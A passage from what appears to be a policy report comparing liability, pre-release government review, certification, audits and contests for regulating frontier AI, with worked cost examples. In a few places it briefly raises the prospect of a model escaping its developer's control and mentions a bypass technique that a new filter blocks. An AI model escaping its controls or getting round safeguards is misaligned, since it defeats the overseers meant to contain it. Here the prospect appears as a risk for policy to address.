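Other official statements support Ball's account of the practice. The commerce secretary wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Decoder cites an internal memo in which Sam Altman said that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "on a customer by customer basis". A developer that had just seen a rival lose its main product could hardly treat such a request as optional. But Ball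 also predicted that the government would refuse every broad release until it had a safety standard, and within weeks it allowed the broad release of both models without one.

The US government finished its framework for evaluating AI models in August and showed it to a small group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government has no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites people familiar with the document, who say it covers leading closed models that pose a national security risk but doesn't clearly define "leading" or "risk". Buyers cannot see the criteria or the results, and they may not know whether a developer submitted its model.

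### Proposals for compulsory approval

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full approval system for frontier models, based on how the United States regulates drugs and aircraft. A company could not sell a frontier model until experiments had convinced a regulator that it was safe. The largest projects would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and the regulator would continue to monitor them afterwards. Salvador acknowledges that someone would first have to define "safe enough" and develop reliable experiments, and that the regulator would need a way to approve harmless models quickly.

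Several newer proposals would give somebody the power to stop a model, but they differ on who should have it.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Who decides | What stops a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador | The largest AI projects | A regulator | Failure to show that it is safe |
| Third Way, a think tank | Developers of frontier models, defined by training and capability | CAISI or private verifiers | Failing a review before release |
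| American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress | Developers of models that meet a government definition | The NSA | Ignoring the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Proof of a severe near-term risk |
| Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework | Every AI company | Federal officials | Failing government tests, if the system is high-risk |

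*Check Before Launch*, a Third Way memo (Sexton, 2026), proposes a review that directly assesses whether a model is safe to release. Decisions to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get access first. Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act provides oversight but doesn't require anyone to determine whether a model is safe before its release.

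Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, so the government could not repeat what it did to Fable 5 without going to court. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation. Anthropic would benefit from both clauses, although it has said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

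The burden of proof matters a great deal when tests are poor. Suppose that developers want to release 20 models, two of which are dangerous, and that tests give a clear and correct answer for only half of each kind. The tests clear nine safe models, catch one dangerous model, and leave nine safe models and one dangerous one undecided. Salvador's rule keeps those ten off the market, while Anthropic's allows all ten. Salvador's rule is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That seems likely if the danger is a pandemic, and less likely if it is a modest increase in fraud.

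Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would require much more than safety testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and government inspectors could order a shutdown. Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. The framework does not define an "AI company", so a bank that builds its own chatbot cannot tell whether it would need a charter.

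All of these proposals face a divided government. Democrats will have majorities in the new Congress under a Republican president, and members of both parties support some compulsory rules for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One bill would go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

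### Delay, favouritism and missing expertise

Ball's main economic objection to these reviews is that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, before rivals catch up. If a model earns $100 million a week for 26 weeks and then almost nothing, a 30-day delay that does not push back the end of that period costs the developer about $430 million, a sixth of the total. The loss is smaller if the review overlaps with the developer's own final tests, or if rivals also have to wait. Customers also lose a month's use of the model, which for a hospital or a security team could matter more than the developer's lost profit.

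The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer release the model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This limits delays for developers, but it leaves the public exposed if the agency has too few staff to finish its reviews on time. For example, if an agency can carry out only one 60-day review at a time, it completes six a year, so if developers submit 15 models that year, nine go on sale without a finished review.

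Ball also argues that developers can learn to build good safeguards only by watching large numbers of people use them. Developers learn less about ordinary users from a preview for 20 companies than from a public release, but experts can still test for severe misuse first.

A second worry is that rules protect the largest companies. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House framework does this, because the biggest developers know what it contains. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nolan reports that some people expect this to help smaller developers, who would avoid the reviews, while others fear that customers will choose closed models because they look government-approved. Publishing the criteria would remove the advantage of knowing them, but it would not stop customers from preferring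 reviewed models, as they should if the review is good.

Political discretion is harder to fix. Sexton asks whether the government would have treated a similar bypass of an OpenAI model the same way, given that Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. Outsiders cannot tell without published criteria. Private verifiers or a judge would give the White House less control over the decision, but a judge would have to rule on the same disputed test results, possibly with a dangerous model already in use. Jayapal's framework could make the problem worse, because a large company's right to operate would depend on a vote in Congress.

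Expertise is scarce in both Washington and Brussels. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, in Independent en Español, reports that CAISI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The article puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Sexton puts it at $15 million and wants at least $100 million. More money would help, but developers can pay experts far more than governments can.

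Agencies can use the expertise of private evaluators. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, says these evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The evaluators could still do much of the unclassified testing, leaving the government to study questions such as whether a model could help build a weapon.

Any threshold will miss some dangerous systems. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations falls under Europe's rules for systemic risk but outside SB 53. A developer can sometimes stay below both limits by training a small model to imitate a larger one. SB 53's heavier duties also depend on revenue, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and escape them. Anthropic's policy framework from June reduces this gap by also covering developers that train very large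 models and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Measuring what a model can do is more accurate in principle, and the June order takes this approach. But it covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at biology would not qualify. The European rules use a simple number and let officials add exceptions, which seems a reasonable compromise if officials identify the exceptions in time.

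### Have the rules changed what developers do?

The clearest changes followed direct pressure from the US government. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The filter interrupts harmless coding work more often than before. If weaker models could already do everything the technique unlocked, customers are putting up with these interruptions for very little extra safety.

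OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public for about two weeks after opening the preview. The company would not otherwise have released the model this way, and said that such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The government can therefore change a release at short notice. Nobody has shown that the delay prevented any harm, and doing so would be difficult because the public cannot see what the tests found.

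In Europe, developers have signed the Code, reported incidents and answered the AI Office's questions. When Hardwareluxx wrote about those questions, the Commission had not found a breach or punished anyone. No public evidence yet shows that a developer has withheld or redesigned a frontier model because of the AI Act, although a company could do so without announcing it.

SB 53 has produced documents such as the compliance framework that Anthropic published shortly before the law took effect, but Anthropic had first published a voluntary safety policy in 2023. Researchers could test whether the law improved such policies by scoring the new ones on the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025. They could also measure changes in conduct by comparing how long developers tested their models, and how often they used outside evaluators, before and after January 2026. California's first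 public summary of incident reports is due in 2027, and no effect of New York's law could be visible before that year.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September has no results to examine yet either. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

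## How do the instruments compare, and which combine well?

Europe has both safety rules for AI and a directive on product liability, and California lets courts consider a voluntary audit. Using two instruments on the same harm may be wasteful, or each may make up for a weakness in the other. This depends on the kind of harm and on why each instrument falls short alone.

### Four questions about a harm

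Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

- whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether the companies could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether their victims would sue
- how much each system costs to run

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, so it works best when they understand the risk, can pay for the harm and expect to be sued. Regulation doesn't depend on whether a company can pay or its victims sue, but the authorities have to know which precautions to require. Shavell thought societies had broadly chosen well between the two, since they leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

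*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives the example of a homeowner cutting down a tree, where the threat of a lawsuit encourages care at a lower running cost than a permit system would. With air pollution, writing good rules is cheaper than having every victim sue the polluters.

The table applies the four considerations to three kinds of harm from AI.

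| | Loss to the buyer | Small losses to many strangers | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk? | Usually the developer | The developer, though a regulator may see patterns that victims miss | Possibly nobody |
| Could the developer pay? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Would victims sue? | Often, if they notice the harm and the contract allows it | Rarely | Yes, but only after the disaster |
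| Which is cheaper to run? | Usually liability | Usually regulation | Either is cheap next to the harm |

Liability works well for many losses to buyers, because a business that loses $2 million through an AI system's mistake knows whom to sue and can afford a lawyer. It works less well when the contract caps the developer's liability or the buyer never notices the mistake.

Lawsuits work less well for small losses to many strangers. If criminals use a model to steal $20 from each of a million people, the damage is $20 million, but no victim will hire a lawyer over $20. The victims could sue together if they knew which model the criminals had used, but legal costs would take much of the money. By contrast, Ball cites an estimate that victims receive 85% of the damages under a separate federal scheme for vaccine injuries. A regulator could fine the developer without a million separate claims,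 but it would still have to trace the fraud to the model.

In a catastrophe, the developer could not pay and lawsuits would come too late, so regulation has a clear advantage over liability if the regulator knows what to require. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that regulation can also correct for companies underestimating a risk that the regulator understands better. Governments may understand threats from biological weapons better than developers do, because they hold classified information. They are less likely to know more than a developer's own staff about whether a new model will try to escape its controls.

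Some scholars would rely more on liability than this comparison suggests. While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that liability should be the key mechanism, divided carefully between the companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in use, and that researchers have neglected what should happen after such harms occur. This is a good reason to compensate victims but a weaker argument for using liability to prevent harm, because a developer that cannot foresee a harm will not take precautions against it under either liability or regulation.

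### The instruments side by side

The next table compares the main instruments by what people must know for them to work and whose harms they cover.

| Instrument | Who must know what | Whose harms it covers | When it acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers must notice failures and know who caused them | Mostly customers' | After harm | Rare failures go unnoticed |
| Prequalification | A gatekeeper must tell safe suppliers from unsafe ones | Buyers', and others' if the criteria include them | Before purchase | Unsafe suppliers pass, or buyers go around the list |
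| Certification | A certifier must judge safety, and buyers must understand the certificate | Mostly buyers' | Before purchase | Certifiers please the companies that pay them |
| Licensed verifiers | The government must tell careful verifiers from careless ones | Anyone's, if the standard includes them | Before and after release | Verifiers compete to be lenient |
| Negligence | A court must know what caused the harm and which precautions were reasonable | Those of anyone who can sue | After harm | Victims cannot prove carelessness |
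| Strict liability | A court must know what caused the harm | Those of anyone who can sue | After harm | The developer cannot pay, or nobody can trace the harm |
| Insurance | An insurer must tell careful customers from careless ones | Those the customer would have to pay for | Before and after harm | Premiums ignore precautions, or policies exclude disasters |
| Staged release | A regulator must estimate the risk and learn from a trial | Anyone's, if the trial measures them | Before wide release | Small trials miss rare failures |
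| Risk-based rules | Regulators must know which systems are dangerous | Anyone's, if the rules include them | Before and after release | Dangerous systems fall below the threshold, or developers assess themselves too kindly |

Most checks made before harm occurs rely on the same imperfect tests of AI models, which limits how much each additional check helps. If two checks each miss 25% of unsafe models for unrelated reasons, only about 6% get past both. If both use the same benchmark, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. Instruments combine better when they rely on different information. For example, an audit depends on someone finding a weakness in advance, while a court case starts from harm that has already happened.

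### When neither instrument is enough alone

In the earlier liability example, a $30 million precaution would halve a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm. A developer with $2 billion in assets skips it, because the precaution lowers its expected damages by only $10 million.

Adding an audit with a 40% chance of detecting that the developer skipped the precaution, and a $60 million penalty, creates an expected penalty of $24 million. That is also less than the $30 million cost of the precaution, so the audit would not be enough without liability. With both, skipping the precaution costs the developer an expected $34 million, so the developer takes it.

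The audit helps because the penalty comes before the disaster, while the developer can still pay. A penalty above $75 million would be enough even without liability, but when auditors make mistakes, larger penalties do more damage.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Mistaken penalties.** If the auditor also penalises 10% of developers that did take the precaution, the audit is worth only $18 million as an incentive, and the total falls to $28 million.
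- **Optimism.** A developer that thinks the disaster is half as likely expects the precaution to save it only $5 million in damages. The total is then $29 million.
- **Protection in court.** If passing the audit makes lawsuits harder to win, the audit weakens the liability it is supposed to supplement.
- **The cost of the audit.** The precaution makes society $20 million better off, so an audit that costs more than that is not worth having for this purpose.

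The incentives add up here because both make skipping the precaution more expensive. In Shavell's model, the regulator instead enforces a minimum level of care. Each company takes either that level of care or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher.

To see what that achieves, suppose that a developer spending x million dollars on safety has a 1 in x chance of an accident. An accident costs h million, so the total cost to society is

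x + h/x

which is lowest when x is the square root of h. One developer's accident would cost $100 million, so it should spend $10 million. Another's would cost $4.9 billion, so it should spend $70 million. A regulator that cannot tell them apart has to set one standard for both, and the best one is $50 million. If courts make developers pay only a quarter of the time, liability leads each developer to spend half of what it should.

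| Policy | Less dangerous developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Total cost, including expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Liability alone | $5 million | $35 million | $200 million |
| Both, with a $10 million standard | $10 million | $35 million | $195 million |
| Ideal | $10 million | $70 million | $160 million |

In this case, combining liability with regulation works slightly better than using either alone, and the best standard is far lower than it would be under regulation alone. Liability already makes the dangerous developer spend $35 million, so the regulator can stop requiring $50 million from a developer that doesn't need to spend it.

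If courts made developers pay only 4% of the time, liability would be too weak to help, and the regulator should return to the $50 million standard. If courts always made developers pay in full, liability alone would produce the ideal outcome. Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is best between these extremes.

### When developers cannot predict the courts

Another reason to combine liability with regulation, besides limited wealth and missed lawsuits, is that negligence can fail when companies do not know how much care a court will expect (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990).

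In the example below, spending and harm are in millions of dollars. Society does best if the developer spends 50, which gives the lowest total of spending and expected harm. The developer pays for harm only if a court decides that it should have spent more. When courts are unpredictable, the developer estimates its chance of having to pay at 60% if it spends 20, 50% if it spends 50, and 40% if it spends 70. When courts are predictable, the chances are 100%, 50% and 0%.

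| Safety spending | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost, unpredictable courts | Developer's expected cost, predictable courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 68 | 100 |
| 50 | 45 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| 70 | 35 | 84 | 70 |

When courts are unpredictable, the developer spends only 20 on care, because spending more does little to improve its chances in court. When courts are fairly predictable, it spends 70, which is too much, because a little extra spending makes it safe from lawsuits.

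A safety rule can correct the first mistake even if it demands less than the ideal. Kolstad and colleagues assume that courts never accept less care than the regulator requires, so once a rule requires spending of at least 30, the developer can no longer hope that a court will accept less. If it spends exactly 30, it now expects to lose in court and pay for the remaining 67 in expected harm, for a total cost of 97. Suppose that before the rule, the developer saw a 57% chance that a court would demand more than 30. The rule then raises its chance of losing after spending 50 from 50% to 88%, for a total cost of about 90. Spending 70 would bring the total cost to about 95, so the developer spends 50.

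If the developer was already spending too much, the same rule could make matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by adding one more mild assumption.

American courts have decided very few cases about frontier AI, so developers can hardly predict what the courts will require. This uncertainty makes the argument for a safety rule fairly strong today, even for developers rich enough to pay any damages. The argument should weaken as courts decide more cases. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives a more lasting reason to combine liability with safety rules: damages cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury.

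### Less liability in return for a certificate

A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join. Ball proposes protecting them from lawsuits over misuse. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates linked to caps on liability, modelled on the American law for nuclear power.

Kierans and colleagues disagree with Ball about misuse. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by others if the operators' own security was inadequate, and they think AI developers should remain responsible too. The nuclear comparison seems better when a developer could easily have blocked the misuse, while Ball's comparison with the telephone network seems better when the criminal used an ordinary ability that nobody could sensibly remove.

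Whether the exchange makes AI safer depends on the check developers must pass to get the certificate. For the same $30 million precaution, suppose certificates are free, careful developers always get one, and a certificate removes all liability.

| Developer | Without certificates | Share of careless applicants the check must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, and courts always hold it liable | Takes the precaution | More than 30% |
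| Can pay $10 billion, and courts hold it liable half the time | Skips it | More than 60% |
| Can pay $2 billion, and courts always hold it liable | Skips it | No check is good enough |

The first developer would have been careful without the certificate. If the check catches only 20% of careless applicants, the developer can now save money by skipping the precaution and hoping to pass. The certificate then brings it under oversight but makes it less safe. A good check makes the second developer safer, because failing would leave it exposed to lawsuits. The third developer has so little to lose in court that protection from lawsuits is worth less to it than the precaution costs. It may still apply, since the certificate is free, but it will not become safer.

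These figures also assume that a developer cannot reapply after failing. If it could, it would always apply without the precaution first, and take the precaution only if it failed. The certifier could discourage this by charging for each attempt or making failed applicants wait.

A cap on liability is milder than full protection from liability, but it can still remove too much of the incentive for safety. Capping damages at $2 billion would give the richest developer the same $10 million incentive as a developer with only $2 billion in assets. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

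Weakening liability also gives a developer's insurer less reason to inspect the developer. Trout argues that if insurers are good at reducing a harm, that is a reason to make developers more liable for it, whereas such a certificate makes them less liable.

A certificate may have some legal value without any special protection. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can already influence how American courts decide what counts as reasonable care. But following common practice is not always enough to show reasonable care. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one too. A developer that meets a weak industry standard could likewise be held liable.

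### Letting developers choose between an audit and liability

Regulators could also learn from what developers choose. In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues that the basic difficulty is asymmetric information, because regulators often cannot observe a company's true costs or daily behaviour. He says companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms that chose better than people did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. This is one adviser's account of his own clients, but it illustrates how a badly designed rule can lead companies to abandon useful AI.

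Fryer proposes a menu with two options. A company can give a certified auditor full access and face lighter rules, or it can keep its secrets and accept strict liability for the harm it causes. If the menu works, safe companies choose the audit and unsafe ones choose liability, so the regulator can tell them apart.

Suppose a safe developer causes $30 million in expected harm a year and an unsafe one causes $100 million. The audit costs $20 million and replaces liability. It catches 80% of unsafe developers, which then pay a $150 million penalty.

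| Developer | Expected cost of the audit | Expected cost of strict liability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $20 million | $30 million | Audit |
| Unsafe | $140 million | $100 million | Liability |

The menu needs an accurate auditor. If the auditor caught only half of unsafe developers, the audit would cost them an expected $95 million, so they would choose it and pretend to be safe. If the auditor wrongly penalised 10% of safe developers, the audit would cost them $35 million, and they would choose liability instead. With these costs, no penalty can separate safe from unsafe developers unless the auditor is more than eight times as likely to fail an unsafe developer as a safe one.

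The menu also works only if developers can pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and its yearly chance is 0.3% for the safe developer and 1% for the unsafe one. If each has $2 billion in assets, the expected cost of liability is only $6 million a year for the safe developer and $20 million for the unsafe one. Both choose liability, so neither is audited.

The more basic problem is that developers may not know how safe they are. If each thinks it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it expects the audit to cost $80 million and liability to cost $65 million, so safe and unsafe developers both choose liability. If all of them are sure they are safe, they all choose the audit. In either case, the regulator cannot tell from their choices which developers are safe. The audit may still identify some of the unsafe ones, but the regulator could have achieved that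 by requiring everyone to have one.

The menu should therefore work better for risks that a company can measure, such as errors in a hiring tool it has used for years, than for the rare failures of a new frontier model. A company can also become careless after it chooses, so the auditor would have to keep checking.

### Rewarding developers that exceed the standard

A fixed safety standard gives developers no reason to do more than it requires. Liability can give them a reason, but only if they expect to pay damages. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest instead.

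Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model. The regulator rejects every model below a minimum standard, pairs the others at random, and rewards the safer model in each pair. The reward might be a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because developers cannot recover what they spent if they lose.

Suppose a developer values the reward at v. On top of the cost of meeting the standard, its best extra spending is

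v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where F(z) is the share of competing developers that value the reward at less than z. If their valuations are spread evenly between zero and $40 million, a developer that values the reward at $20 million expects to win half the time and spends an extra $5 million. One that values it at $40 million spends an extra $20 million.

Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the contest raises spending on safety by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. They base these figures on assumptions about how much developers value approval and the reward, not on observations of companies.

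Their one experiment with real models tested fairness. They trained image classifiers to recognise gender. When they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports their assumption that spending more improves a model's score, at least for that measure.

The contest also assumes that the regulator can measure safety on a single scale. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons but readily writes fraud scripts might get the same score as one that does the reverse, depending on how the regulator weighs the two. Developers competing for a reward would have more reason to improve whatever the test measures and neglect the rest. With only a few frontier developers, luck also matters, since the two safest models could be paired with each other and one would get nothing. Bornstein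 and colleagues suggest repeating the random pairing and dividing the reward according to the number of wins.

### When few customers understand the certificate

Certification, liability and minimum standards can all make AI more reliable, in different ways. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares them in a model of generative AI. Two companies each choose whether to offer a reliable system, which costs more and works more slowly, or an unreliable one. The developer of a reliable system can buy an honest certificate, but only some customers understand it.

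For example, suppose a reliable system is worth 40 more to each customer but costs 5 more to run, and its slowness makes it worth 5 less to the customer. Everyone who used it would be better off by 30. If only a quarter of customers recognise its reliability, buyers value the improvement at 10 on average, which only offsets the 10 lost to running costs and slowness. A developer then earns nothing extra by offering the system, so it has no financial reason to develop it.

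The next table assumes that developing the reliable system costs each developer 4 per potential customer and that, before that cost, each earns 5 per potential customer when both offer the same system. It excludes the cost of the certificate.

| Policy | Most a developer would pay to be the only reliable one | What the two developers offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Two unreliable systems |
| A certificate that half of customers understand | 3.9 | Two unreliable systems |
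| Liability that costs unreliable developers 10 more per customer | 3.9 | Two unreliable systems |
| The certificate and liability together | 8.9 | Two reliable systems |
| A ban on unreliable systems | Not applicable | Two reliable systems |

Here too, the certificate and liability each fail alone but succeed together. Their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects because the certificate brings the reliable developer more customers and liability gives it a cost advantage on each one.

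Zhang and colleagues also suggest reducing liability for certified providers. They argue that this would probably work better than either instrument alone when both buyers' understanding and developers' incentives are poor, but they do not prove it. Their model assumes that certificates are truthful, so it ignores the risk that a careless developer gets both the certificate and the reduced liability.

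A ban does not require customers to understand anything, but it removes cheap, fast systems from people who can use them safely. Someone brainstorming names for a cat doesn't need a system as reliable as one that checks prescriptions. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour minimum standards for particular high-stakes uses. Such standards are harder to arrange for a frontier model that the same company sells for both high-stakes and low-stakes uses.

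The model leaves out harm to people other than the buyer, which buyers have little reason to pay to prevent. Certification would therefore do less to reduce fraud or cyberattacks than these figures suggest. Liability could still make the developer pay for such harm if victims could trace it to the developer, and a minimum standard could ban the systems that cause it if a regulator could identify them.
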